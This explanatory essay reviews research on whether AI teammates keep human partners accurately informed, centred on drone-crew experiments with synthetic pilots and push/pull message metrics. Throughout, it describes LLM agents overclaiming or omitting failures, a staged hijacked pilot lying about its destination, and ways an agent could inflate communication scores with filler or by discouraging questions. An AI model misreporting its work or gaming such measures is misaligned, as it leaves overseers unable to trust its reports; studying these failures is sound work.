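# Measuring whether AI teammates keep their human partners accurately informed

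## What keeping a partner informed means, and the drone experiments that studied it

People who share a task with an AI system often depend on the system to tell them how the work is going. A programmer who gives a job to a coding agent reads the agent's report of what it changed and which tests it ran. A photographer working with a software pilot on a drone crew reads the pilot's messages about height, speed and destination. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), and more recently in AI safety, have tried to measure whether people who get such messages correctly understand what is happening. They count and time the messages, quiz the people who receive them, stage failures to see who notices, and compare an AI's reports with logs of what it did.

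AI developers now have a practical reason to care about this, because agents built on large language models sometimes report work they did not do. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the documents it publishes about its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors of GPT-5.6 in coding work.

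Much of the older evidence about the human side comes from a drone simulator in Arizona. By 2016, Nancy Cooke, who studies teams at Arizona State University, and her colleagues had run ten major studies of crews with it. In some of the later studies, the pilot was a synthetic teammate, which is a software agent (or a person posing as one) with its own role and duties on a team. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the laboratory and two of the experiments most relevant to this subject.

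### From an event to what a person does about it

Suppose a photographer needs the drone at 3,000 feet over a target, and it has sunk to 2,500. The pilot's instruments or software may register this event, which makes it part of the pilot's record. The pilot may then send the photographer a message about it. She may read the message, come to believe that the drone is too low, and act on that belief by changing her camera settings or telling the pilot to climb. Information can be lost at each step from event to record to message to belief to action, and the reasons differ from step to step.

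Sometimes the AI has the facts wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes that Anthropic acknowledges its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A subagent is a second AI that the main agent assigns to part of a job. If the subagent's claim is false, the main agent's message may agree with everything in its own record and still mislead the user.

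Failures between the record and the message are easier to avoid, because the AI has the fact but doesn't pass it on to its partner. Overclaiming means reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. Researchers judge hallucination against the input or knowledge of the world, but to find an overclaim they need only the log of the agent's tool use, which the agent already has in its context. An agent can also mislead by omission, which means leaving out a fact that the partner needs, even if everything it writes is true. For example, a work report, which is an agent's own account of what it did and found, might list eight tests that passed and leave out the ninth, which failed.

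A set of true messages can still produce a false belief. Cooke and colleagues gave their crews instruction sheets that include an example. The navigator writes that the next waypoint is SEL, an exit point. Before the navigator can add anything, the photographer asks for an altitude above 3,000, which applies to the current target, H-area. The navigator then writes that there are no restrictions, meaning at SEL. Anyone who reads the three messages in order may apply the altitude limit to SEL and then find that the next message contradicts it. The sheet warns people against confusing a synthetic pilot in this way, but a person reading a busy chat could be confused just as easily.

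*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an overseer, the person who must judge, correct or approve what an AI does, is effective if and only if four conditions hold: causal power (the ability to influence the system), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Messages from the AI bear mainly on epistemic access, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes as knowledge of the system, its state, the interventions open to the overseer and their consequences, so a status report alone is not enough. Because knowledge and the power to act are separate conditions, a photographer may know that the drone is heading for the wrong place and have no way to redirect it. She may also do the right thing out of habit, without knowing that anything was wrong. What people do is therefore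 fairly weak evidence, taken alone, of what they knew.

Each of the usual measures covers only part of this chain. A message count covers only the messages, a comparison with logs covers the record and the message, and a quiz covers belief. In a staged failure, the experimenter chooses the event and observes the action, but has to infer everything in between. These gaps make it possible to game a measure, intentionally or not, by raising the score without improving what it is supposed to show. For instance, if developers reward an agent for frequent updates, it can send more of them without adding useful information.

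### Who needs to know what

Human factors researchers use the term situation awareness for a person's knowledge of what is happening in a task, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A related term, transparency, describes how far an AI system lets its overseer know what it is doing, why, and what the result is likely to be. Few people who study working crews think the best-informed team is one in which everybody knows everything. *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System*, a study of the crew of an E-3D surveillance aircraft during simulated air battles, argues that complete sharing is not always necessary, because different crew members have different purposes.

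Cooke's group takes this further with its theory of interactive team cognition. *Team Cognition as Interaction* argues that a team's thinking lies in the exchanges between its members, and that researchers need to measure it at the level of the team. Researchers had traditionally traced it to what individual members know and how that knowledge is spread among them. The theory grew out of work with all-human drone crews. In *The Role of Individual and Team Cognition in Uninhabited Air Vehicle Command-and-Control*, Cooke had already recommended paying more attention to ongoing coordination and less to static knowledge.

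A drone crew can hold, between them, every fact the mission requires and still fail because the navigator does not pass an altitude limit to the pilot in time. A crew in which each member knows only their own part can do very well, provided that each fact reaches the person who has to use it in time. The pilot does not need to know which shutter speed suits the camera, and the photographer can usually manage without the flight plan. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, similarly argues that adding an AI teammate does not automatically improve results, because team cognition emerges from patterns of interaction and not from capability alone.

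In this research, pushing means giving a teammate information that nobody has asked for, such as a status update, and pulling means asking a teammate for information. How much an AI should push is hard to decide because what a partner needs is not clear-cut. Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, points out that a photographer does not normally need the waypoint details that the navigator sends to the pilot, but that a copy might help the photographer plan ahead and negotiate with the pilot. Reading it might also distract the photographer at a bad moment, since all coordination takes attention.

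Researchers use the term team situation awareness in two senses. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of work on crews that operate ships from a distance, defines it as a shared understanding of current and future situations. Cooke's group defines it as the team's ability to notice in time that something has changed and correct for it, involving only the members who are absolutely necessary. For example, a drone drifts toward a forbidden zone, the navigator spots the drift, and the pilot turns away while the photographer goes on adjusting the focus. The team was fully aware by the Cooke group's definition but not by the maritime one, because the photographer, one of its three members, didn't know about the drift.

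Neither definition quite covers whether a particular person received an accurate account of what they needed to know. I think the action-based one is the better guide to whether a crew will get its photographs, but an exchange of messages can run smoothly even when the information is false. If a pilot announces the wrong destination promptly, clearly and to the right teammate, the exchange looks like good coordination. The error may show up later as a missed target or a lost aircraft, or the crew may be lucky and it may never show up, even though the navigator was misinformed the whole time.

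### The drone task

McNeese, Demir and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that the simulator imitates the ground control station of the Predator, a United States Air Force drone. Three crew members fly one aircraft and try to take good photographs of ground targets. The navigator plans the route and issues its speed and altitude restrictions. The pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed. The photographer sets the camera, takes the pictures and judges them against a folder of good examples.

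For each target the crew should go through the same sequence, which the researchers call information, negotiation and feedback:

1. The navigator gives the pilot the information about the next waypoint: its name and type, any airspeed or altitude restriction, and the effective radius around it.
2. The pilot and the photographer negotiate an altitude and airspeed that suit both the restrictions and the camera.
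3. The photographer gives feedback to the other two about whether the photograph is good, so that the crew can move on.

A mission lasts at most 40 minutes and normally has 11 or 12 targets, which leaves between three and four minutes for each. The busiest missions have 20 targets, or about two minutes for each. With so little time, a late message can make the team fail on a target almost as easily as a wrong one can.

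The pilot mostly receives information in this sequence. It has to say something during the negotiation, but no step requires it to report that it has misunderstood a waypoint or is about to leave before the photographer has finished. A pilot could follow every step and still not tell its partners what they would most want to know. Pushing information matters most for surprises like these, because a partner who doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to ask.

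Crew members communicate only by text chat during a mission. They cannot see one another, and the pilot sits in a separate room. This helps the researchers, because the software logs every message with its sender, recipient and time sent. In the first experiment below, the log also recorded when the recipient read each message. This is slightly better evidence of what the recipient believed than most workplaces would provide, though a reading time shows only that someone opened the message.

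A crew's success is separate from its messages, and the laboratory scores it in two main ways, neither of which accounts for what a crew member believed. For a whole mission, each team starts with 1,000 points and loses some for time spent in warning and alarm states, for missed targets and for a low rate of good photographs, which counts most. For a single target, the team again starts with 1,000 points, loses one for every second the drone spends inside the target's radius, and loses another 200 if the photograph is bad or missing.

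### Three experiments with a pilot who was, or seemed to be, synthetic

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), a summary by members of the same group, treats three of the experiments as a series.

| Experiment | Teams | Who was the pilot | What the researchers varied | Missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 teams, 60 recruits | A recruit | Half the teams believed the pilot was synthetic, half that it was a person elsewhere | 5, in one session |
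| Second | 30 teams, 70 recruits | A cognitive model, a novice or a scripted expert, with 10 teams each | The kind of pilot | 5, in one session |
| Third | 22 teams, 44 recruits | A trained experimenter posing as synthetic | Failures injected during the missions, on the same schedule for every team | 10, in two sessions one or two weeks apart |

The first experiment used a variation of the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the AI. That person usually knows about the deception, but here the pilot was an ordinary recruit, chosen by lot, who did not know that the navigator and photographer took them for a machine. The pilot wrote in normal English in both conditions, so any difference between the two groups of teams should come from what the partners believed about the pilot, not from what the pilot could do. The design's weakness is that the partners may not have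 held that belief. When asked afterwards whether they had at any time suspected a human pilot, 90 percent of the navigators and photographers on the supposedly synthetic teams said yes. Cooke and colleagues blame the question's leading wording, but concede that they cannot tell how many had really guessed.

For the second experiment, the Air Force Research Laboratory supplied a real software pilot written in ACT-R, a framework for computer models that imitate human memory, vision and movement. The pilot was very large for a cognitive model, with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It had separate components for understanding language, producing it, flying the aircraft and keeping track of the situation. But it understood ordinary chat poorly, so the researchers gave its partners message templates so that they could study teamwork. They also warned partners in the instructions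 that the pilot would probably not recognize "haere" as a misspelling of "H-area". The pilot could fail to understand ambiguous messages, and some made it malfunction.

Ten other teams had a novice human pilot, recruited like the other participants. In the last ten, the pilot was an experimenter who knew the task well and followed a script, asking teammates for information at the right moments so that it reached the crew in time. The researchers meant this condition to show how well a crew could do with a highly effective pilot.

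Two features of this design limit what it can show about messages. The software pilot's partners wrote to a template, while the novice's partners could write freely, so differences in how the crews communicated may reflect the template as much as the pilot. The expert had experience with the task as well as a script, so if the expert's crews do better, skilled flying may be part of the reason.

In the third experiment, a hidden person again played the pilot, this time a well-trained one who sat in another room and imitated the restricted vocabulary of the earlier software pilot. The partners again had sheets of suitable messages. After one undisturbed mission, the researchers began to inject failures. Some removed information from a crew member's display, so that a teammate had to supply it. In others, the pilot misunderstood all or part of a waypoint, or flew on without waiting for the photograph.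 Near the end of the final mission, the researchers simulated a cyber-attack in which the pilot flew the drone toward enemy territory and denied that it was going there. Demir, McNeese and colleagues, in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, describe the hijacked pilot as giving the team false and detrimental information about the destination. This attack, which each team faced once, was the closest the series came to an AI that lies to its partners.

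Accounts of this experiment differ on how many teams took part. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* reports 20 teams and 40 participants, while Lematta, McNeese and colleagues, and Demir and colleagues all report 22 teams. Lematta excluded two teams from one analysis, one for measurement error and one for extremely poor performance, which may explain the smaller figure.

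Only one of these pilots was software, and it used language far less capably than AI agents do in 2026. The others were people, and the one in the third experiment imitated that software by using a restricted vocabulary. The experiments therefore cannot show how informative a current agent would be, but they are evidence about how people behave with a partner that they believe is a machine, or that communicates badly or falsely, and about how the measures perform. Even this evidence may not apply to other types of team. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team, by features such as how far the members depend on one another, who leads and how messages flow, and they question whether findings transfer from one type to another. For example, they contrast an AI that helps one person check faces at the door of a building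 with an AI that joins two people on an aerial photography mission. The drone crew differs in a similar way from a programmer working alone with a coding agent, since the photographer can ask the navigator whether the pilot's account makes sense, while the programmer may have no third teammate to ask.

### An invented mission

The measures pick up different parts of the chain, so it helps to apply them all to one example. The following mission and its numbers are invented. Two synthetic pilots, A and B, each fly the mission with their own human partners. Ten events occur that the partners must know about, such as the drone leaving a target early, changing altitude, or setting course for a new destination.

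| Invented example | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Events the partners must know about | 10 | 10 |
| Messages the pilot volunteers | 12 | 36 |
| Volunteered messages that report an event correctly | 9 | 6 |
| Volunteered messages that report an event falsely | 0 | 1 |
| Routine volunteered messages | 3 | 29 |
| Events the pilot reports only when asked | 1 | 0 |
| Events the pilot never mentions | 0 | 3 |
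| Questions the partners ask | 4 | 3 |

Each correct message concerns a different event. Pilot A tells its partners about nine of the ten events without being asked, and they learn of the tenth from the answer to one of their four questions. That answer is not counted among the 12 volunteered messages. Pilot B reports six events correctly and gives a false destination for a seventh. It never mentions the other three, and none of its partners' three questions is about them. Its 29 routine messages are all true, but they cover matters such as a steady airspeed, which the partners did not need to know.

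The example specifies what the pilots send and what the partners ask, but not what the partners end up believing, because that depends on which messages they read and how they understand them.

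## Counting what the AI volunteers and what people have to ask for

Messages are the easiest step to measure between an event and a person's response to it, because the chat log already records them all. Coders only have to sort them into pushes (information someone volunteers) and pulls (requests for information). Researchers who study teams expect a well-coordinated team to push more than it pulls, because its members anticipate what the others will need. That expectation makes sense for people who are trying to help one another and know how, but it is much less clear that the counts can identify an AI teammate that leaves its partners misinformed.

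### How coders sort the messages

In the second drone experiment, two experimenters tagged eight kinds of verbal behavior in the crews' chat. For the third, the researchers kept the five kinds they could classify as pushing or pulling, and dropped positive, negative and unclear communication.

| Code | Counts as | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| General status update | Push | Telling teammates about the current status |
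| Suggestion | Push | Making suggestions to teammates |
| Planning ahead | Push | Anticipating next steps and making rules for later encounters |
| Inquiry about the status of others | Pull | Asking teammates about conditions, directions or ranges |
| Repeated request | Pull | Asking again for the same information or action |

Two experimenters coded the messages independently. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement two people would reach by luck:

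kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders would agree on half the messages by guessing but actually agree on 92 percent, kappa is (0.92 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.84. A kappa of zero means the coders agree no more often than they would by guessing, and a kappa of one means they always agree. Kappa was high in the third experiment, at 0.844 for pushing and 0.861 for pulling, and was 0.774 across all eight behaviors in the second.

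High agreement means that two people apply the same definitions in the same way, but the definitions can still sort messages oddly. In one sample message from the checklist that Cooke and colleagues used in the first experiment, the navigator asks the pilot whether they are headed to the next target, since they appear to be off course. The checklist classifies this as an inquiry, a category that later became pulls, although the message contains the kind of warning a pilot needs. In another sample message, the pilot asks the navigator where the crew is going after a certain waypoint. The checklist classifies this as planning, a category that later became pushes, although the message is a question.

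Neither scheme has a code for whether a message is true, or for whether the recipient needed it.

### The anticipation ratio

Researchers often combine the two counts into one number, the anticipation ratio. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, take it from a 1999 article by Entin and Serfaty and calculate it like this:

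anticipation ratio = number of pushes ÷ number of pulls

If the navigator knows that the pilot will soon need the altitude limit for the next waypoint and sends it early, the pilot doesn't have to ask. One message replaces two, and neither person has to interrupt other work for a question. Over a whole mission, teammates who foresee one another's needs should push more information and pull less, so the ratio of pushes to pulls should rise. Researchers call this implicit coordination. Butchibabu (2016) credits Entin and Serfaty with finding that teams who use more of it make fewer errors when the workload is heavy. On the podcast MINDWORKS, Serfaty and Cooke discuss good teams that talked less than poor ones because their members knew each other's roles and spoke only about the important parts of a situation. Cooke links this to the 1999 article.

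Papers use different formulas for the ratio. Butchibabu describes it as total communications divided by requests (pulls), rather than pushes divided by pulls. Suppose a team's messages are all pushes, pulls or answers, and every pull gets one answer. Butchibabu's ratio then equals the pushes-over-pulls ratio plus two, so a team that pushes exactly as often as it pulls scores 3 instead of 1. Butchibabu also treats any value above one as a sign that a team pushes more than it pulls. That is right for pushes over pulls, but Butchibabu's ratio can never fall below one if the total includes the requests themselves. Ratios from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless they were calculated with the same formula.

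The ratio is also hard to use for judging an AI because Johnson and colleagues calculate it for the whole team. If two people keep each other well informed, their team can score well even when its AI member volunteers nothing.

### A software pilot whose partners asked little

The second experiment compared crews with an expert, software or novice pilot. Cooke and colleagues report the averages below for each kind of crew.

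| Second experiment | Expert pilot | Software pilot | Novice pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score, out of 1,000 | 398 | 293 | 249 |
| Status updates | 25.5 | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 17.9 | 5.5 | 14.2 |
| Questions about others' status, last mission | 12.7 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Repeated requests | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

The expert's crews clearly scored highest, and only they improved over the missions. The software pilot's crews had a higher team score than the novices' crews, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.178). On single targets, the novices' crews scored higher than the software pilot's, averaging 866 points to 820, while the expert's crews averaged 939. The researchers also had to estimate four of the software crews' mission scores, because in those missions the pilot stopped interacting with its partners even when they wrote to it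 correctly and on time.

The all-human crews asked fewer questions over the five missions, as the theory of implicit coordination predicts. The crews with the software pilot asked about as many throughout. Cooke and colleagues take this as a sign that the members of those crews never learned to anticipate one another, and they conclude that these crews asked for information more than they volunteered it.

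The first half of that is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with the counts of 14.9 status updates and fewer than six questions. Dividing each group's updates by the average number of questions it asked in the first and last missions gives a rough ratio of 2.6 for the software pilot's crews, 1.8 for the novices' and 1.7 for the expert's. This leaves out suggestions, planning and the three middle missions, so the exact values mean little, but adding the repeated requests does not change the order. By this measure, the software pilot's crews anticipated one another's needs best, and the expert's crews, which did the job best, came last.

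The number of questions explains this odd result. The software pilot's partners asked few questions from the start, fewer than the novices' crews asked even at the end. They may have had little to gain by asking, because the pilot understood only messages that followed a template, but the experiment did not test this. The expert's script, by contrast, called for well-timed questions, each of which counts as a pull and lowers the ratio.

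People may ask few questions because they already know what they need, because they have given up asking, or because they don't know there is anything to ask about. The ratio improves in all three cases.

### Pushing goes up when things go wrong

In the third experiment, a trained experimenter posed as the pilot, and the researchers compared quiet stretches with staged failures of the equipment or the pilot. They divided each count by the minutes a crew spent on that part of the mission, because failures lasted longer for some crews than for others.

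Across all 22 crews, pushing rose from 1.09 messages a minute without a failure to 1.48 during equipment failures and 1.73 when the pilot failed. Pulling rose too, from 0.78 to 1.21 and then 1.43. The researchers also sorted the crews into high, medium and low performers. The table gives each group's pushes per minute, pulls per minute, and ratio of pushes to pulls.

| Third experiment | No failure | Equipment failure | Pilot failure |
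|---|---|---|---|
| High performers | 1.18 ÷ 0.81 = 1.46 | 1.59 ÷ 1.22 = 1.30 | 2.04 ÷ 1.63 = 1.25 |
| Medium performers | 1.12 ÷ 0.68 = 1.65 | 1.43 ÷ 1.04 = 1.38 | 1.57 ÷ 1.26 = 1.25 |
| Low performers | 0.94 ÷ 0.85 = 1.11 | 1.42 ÷ 1.35 = 1.05 | 1.50 ÷ 1.39 = 1.08 |

High performers pushed the most in every condition. They also asked more as the failures got harder, although the researchers had expected them to ask less to make room for more pushing. When the pilot failed, they asked significantly more than the medium performers did. A ratio of the group averages is cruder than an average of each crew's own ratio, but on this measure the medium performers match or exceed the high performers in every column. The ratio separates the weakest crews from the rest but doesn't identify the best ones.

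The total number of chat messages, whatever their type, did not differ significantly among the three groups (p = 0.802). In the first experiment, crews that sent more messages tended to have lower scores (correlation of −0.34), but with only 20 crews this could be chance.

The push rate alone makes it hard to tell whether a crew is working well or struggling. Low performers pushed 1.50 messages a minute while their pilot was failing, whereas high performers pushed 1.18 when nothing was wrong. Pushing peaked during the most severe failure of understanding, when the pilot acted on the wrong information for a target. The researchers think this probably forced people to keep repeating themselves until the pilot understood, and each repetition counts as a push.

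Suggestions raise a similar problem. The later coding scheme counts every suggestion as a push, but in the first experiment, crews that made more suggestions did worse on their targets. Navigators and photographers who believed their pilot was synthetic made more suggestions, and their crews produced 696 in all, against 511 in the other crews. Cooke and colleagues suspect that people felt a need to control the machine, although the overall difference between the groups was not statistically reliable.

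The link between pushing and performance in the third experiment is also partly circular. The researchers designed the failures so that crews could overcome them only by communicating, then sorted the crews into high, medium and low groups partly by how many failures each had overcome. Unsurprisingly, the high group communicated more during failures. The researchers acknowledge that the failures and the measure may overlap in this way, and their check on total messages at least rules out the possibility that the better crews simply typed more.

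Good crews may seem to talk more partly because messages are counted per minute and good crews solve problems faster. If two crews each send six messages about a failure, and one solves it in three minutes while the other takes six, the faster crew has a rate of two messages a minute and the slower crew a rate of one.

### Training a crew to volunteer more

Better evidence would come from deliberately raising the ratio and seeing what else changes. Johnson and colleagues did something close to this with 30 new teams, each made up of two recruits and an experimenter posing as a synthetic pilot. Ten teams received each of three kinds of training before flying five missions. Control training covered the basics. Coordination training added slides that encouraged people to share essential information, and a practice mission with a pilot who did so promptly. This pilot waited 20 seconds before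 sending or requesting a needed fact, while the pilot in the other two groups waited 60. Calibration training was meant to set realistic expectations. Its slides warned that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and the pilot was slow to reply during practice.

Teams given coordination training had higher anticipation ratios than either of the other groups, and their ratios stayed higher after the pilot returned to its ordinary script. They also handled targets more efficiently than the control teams, but not reliably more efficiently than the calibration teams. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to entrainment, in which people come to match the timing and content of a teammate's messages. That may well be right, but the slides had also told people to share information, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the pilot's example from the effect of that instruction.

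The effect on failures was the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Coordination training, which they had designed to help with equipment failures, made no difference to those but helped teams recover when the pilot failed. Johnson and colleagues suggest that equipment failures called for flexibility, such as getting a fact from a teammate who does not normally supply it, while the training had drilled only the usual sequence of messages. Training a crew to volunteer routine facts can therefore leave it no better prepared when it needs an unusual one.

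One of the staged failures shows how little the ratio has to do with accuracy. It was a simulated cyberattack, as in the third experiment, in which the pilot gave a false destination. If a pilot volunteers a message like that, it counts as a status update under the coding scheme and raises the ratio. If the pilot sends it in reply to a question, it counts as an answer and does not affect the ratio.

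### Volunteered information as a sign of trust

Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, used the same 30 teams to ask whether pushing information could serve as a measure of trust. They define trust in a teammate as the expectation that teammates will share the information they foresee each other needing. Under that definition, a count of volunteered messages might replace a questionnaire, and researchers can count messages during a mission without interrupting anyone. Bhatti also wrote a thesis on the idea, hypothesizing that pushing and self-reported trust would rise together.

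Once the failures began, navigators pushed more information to the AI pilot, while people's trust in it fell. The most likely reason is the one from the third experiment, that a teammate who keeps making mistakes needs to be told more. Bhatti and colleagues say that pushing and trust both increased between the two people on a crew, but this is inconsistent with their finding that navigators trusted photographers more in the routine mission than in the later ones. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say whether trust leads to pushing or pushing leads to trust.

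The scripted pilot in this study only answered questions about its own role and never volunteered anything, so all the pushing in the analysis came from people. The study therefore doesn't show how people respond to an AI that keeps them informed without being asked. The ratios were higher in the training experiment because the people on those crews had learned to tell the AI and each other more, not because the AI told its partners more during the missions.

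### Does more advice from an AI help?

Amresh, Cooke and Fouse (2023), in *Communication Styles in Human-AI Teams Tasked with Urban Search and Rescue Missions*, varied how much advice an AI volunteered. Teams of three had 15 minutes to save victims from a collapsed office building in the video game Minecraft, with advice from a simple rule-based program. In the push condition, the program sent advice whenever a rule fired, for example when the team had no engineer to clear rubble. In the pull condition, it sent advice only when a player asked for it. Four teams each played 24 games and switched conditions halfway through.

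Players received an average of 26.43 pieces of advice per game in the push condition and 6.84 in the pull condition. They followed about the same share of the advice in both conditions and saved about the same number of victims. They followed more pushed advice in total only because they received nearly four times as much of it, and this is the only sense in which participants respond more to pushed advice, as the paper's abstract says they seem to. The conclusion reports no significant difference. The study could have missed a modest benefit, since it had four teams that played the same scenario repeatedly and reportedly got bored, but it offers no reason to think that an AI helps people more by sending them more advice.

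Some of the program's messages suggest why. Under one rule, it congratulated an engineer who had resumed breaking rubble after a reminder. Under another, it told the team at the halfway point that they already had a medic, and added "good job!" Both messages count as guidance, although the engineer knew about the rubble and the team presumably knew who its medic was.

The content of a message made more difference. In an earlier phase of the project, with 18 teams and a hidden person playing the AI, players were more likely to follow advice that described the situation, such as by pointing out unexplored parts of the map, than direct orders. Under the drone coding scheme, the description would count as a status update and the order as a suggestion, but both would go into the same total of pushes.

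*Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?* (Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues, 2018) pooled the results of many studies of human teams and similarly found that team performance was significantly more strongly related to the quality of communication than to its frequency. Of the eight common measures of communication it compared, frequency had the weakest relationship with performance, both when researchers counted messages and when team members estimated how often they communicated. Information elaboration had the strongest, but it partly overlaps with quantity, because one questionnaire item used to measure it is about whether members contributed a lot of information.

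An earlier meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009) distinguished openness, which is how much team members share regardless of who already knows it, from the sharing of unique information, which only some members hold. Marlow and colleagues report that sharing unique information predicted performance better than openness did. In the drone crew, the photographer's own screen normally shows the airspeed, so a pilot who tells her the airspeed is being open but gives her no new information. If the pilot has just misread a waypoint, she cannot see that, so telling her is far more useful than repeating the airspeed.

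There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Quality Beats Quantity in Team Communications*, the benefit of quality appeared in face-to-face teams and in teams whose members already knew each other, but not in virtual or unfamiliar teams. Drone crews who communicate only by text chat are virtual teams, and a person and a new AI agent are arguably a team that is both virtual and unfamiliar. Second, quality in these studies mostly doesn't mean accuracy. Researchers often measure communication by asking team members whether the information they received was clear. A pilot who clearly announced the wrong destination would do well on that question as long as the crew didn't know it was wrong.

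### Scoring the invented mission

In the invented mission, Pilot A volunteers 12 messages and its partners ask four questions, so its anticipation ratio is 12 ÷ 4 = 3. Pilot B volunteers 36 messages and its partners ask three questions, so its ratio is 36 ÷ 3 = 12. Pilot B scores four times as high as Pilot A, even though Pilot B gave a false destination and did not report three events, while Pilot A's partners heard about everything.

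Most of B's lead comes from its 29 routine messages, which were true but useless. Each one counts as much as a warning would, so an agent can get a very high score by telling its user every minute that it is still working. Excluding the routine messages shrinks B's lead but doesn't eliminate it. A then has nine pushes to four questions, or 2.25, and B has seven pushes to three questions, or 2.33. B is still slightly ahead because its false message counts as a push and its partners asked one fewer question.

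A better count would start from the events. Pilot A correctly volunteered nine of the ten things its partners had to know, and Pilot B six. But this count requires a list of what the partners had to know and a way to check each message against the facts. Experimenters who stage the events have both, but a company reviewing its AI agents' chat logs usually has neither. The anticipation ratio is appealing because it needs only the log.

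Splitting messages raises the ratio as effectively as adding filler and is harder to spot. If Pilot A broke each of its 12 messages into three, with the altitude in one, the speed in the next and the waypoint in the last, its ratio would go from 3 to 9. Its partners would get the same information but have more to read. Coders could guard against this by counting facts instead of messages, but coding would take longer and they would disagree more often about what counts as a fact.

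The most harmful way to raise the ratio is to discourage questions. An AI can do this by answering slowly or vaguely, or by failing to understand, until people give up asking. If Pilot A's partners asked one question instead of four, its ratio would rise from 3 to 12 and match Pilot B's, without Pilot A sending any more messages. But they learned about the tenth event only by asking one of those four questions. If they stopped asking altogether, they would never hear of it, and the ratio could not be calculated because the formula would divide by zero.

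## Measuring the timing and pattern of messages

Counting messages does not separate timely warnings from late ones. If the pilot tells the photographer that it is about to leave a target, she can ask it to wait until she has her picture. If it tells her a minute after turning away, the message is just as true and still counts as one push, but she can only ask it to fly back.

*Cognitive Coordination on the Network Centric Battlefield* (Cooke and Myers, 2009) defines coordination as the timely and adaptive pushing and pulling of information. The drone laboratory's observers judge timeliness partly by where the drone is when crew members write to each other, so a trained person must watch every mission. Researchers have also developed scores that a computer can calculate from message times in the chat log.

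### The order and spacing of three messages

A simple score for the sequence of information, negotiation and feedback compares how long before the feedback the other two steps happened:

coordination score = (feedback time − information time) ÷ (feedback time − negotiation time)

Suppose the navigator sends the waypoint information at 0 seconds, the pilot and photographer negotiate at 40 seconds, and the photographer reports a good picture at 100 seconds. The score is 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7. If the negotiation comes first, at 0 seconds, and the information arrives at 40, the score is 60 ÷ 100, or 0.6. As long as the feedback comes last, a score above one means the information arrived before the negotiation that depended on it.

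The ratio doesn't measure how late the messages are overall. If all three come 90 seconds later, it is still 1.7, although the crew may have lost 90 points for time spent circling the target. A high ratio isn't necessarily good either. If the pilot delays the negotiation until 90 seconds, the ratio rises to 100 ÷ 10, or 10, but the photographer has only ten seconds to agree on an altitude, take the picture and report on it.

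In *Team coordination dynamics*, Gorman, Amazeen and Cooke (2010) developed a score to track moment-to-moment changes in the coordination of all-human drone crews. They were more interested in the score's stability than its level. Crews returned for a second session with either the same teammates or new ones. Those with new teammates were more stable, and more stable crews overcame more of the surprises the researchers introduced. Counterintuitively, the crews with less shared history were more adaptable.

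Gorman and Wiltshire (2022), in *A Typology for the Application of Team Coordination Dynamics*, class that analysis among methods that assume a team repeats one pattern throughout the observation period. They argue that coordination in real work mostly keeps changing.

### Finding repeated patterns

Several later drone studies use joint recurrence analysis, which looks for stretches of a mission in which the crew repeats an earlier pattern of writing and silence. Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, explain the method, which works like this:

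1. Divide the mission into minutes. For each crew member, write 1 if they sent at least one message in that minute and 0 if they sent none.
2. Compare every minute with every later minute. If all three crew members have the same values in both, mark a recurrent point.
3. Plot the points on a grid with time along both axes. If minute 1 matches minute 3, and minute 2 matches minute 4, the two points form a diagonal line. The crew has then repeated a sequence, not just a single state.
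4. Calculate determinism, which is the share of recurrent points that lie on diagonal lines.

Written as a formula, where P(l) is the number of diagonal lines that are exactly l points long:

determinism = (sum of l × P(l) over lines of at least the minimum length) ÷ (sum of l × P(l) over all lines)

A lone point is a line of length one, so when the minimum length is two, lone points count only in the denominator.

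Here is an invented crew over six minutes:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pilot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Minutes 1, 3 and 6 match because only the navigator writes in them. Minutes 2 and 4 also match each other. This gives four recurrent points: 1 with 3, 1 with 6, 3 with 6, and 2 with 4. The points 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 form a diagonal line of length two, and the other two points stand alone. Determinism is therefore 2 of 4, or 50 percent. The recurrence rate is the share of all possible pairs of minutes that match, here 4 of 15, or 27 percent. A 40-minute mission has 780 possible pairs.

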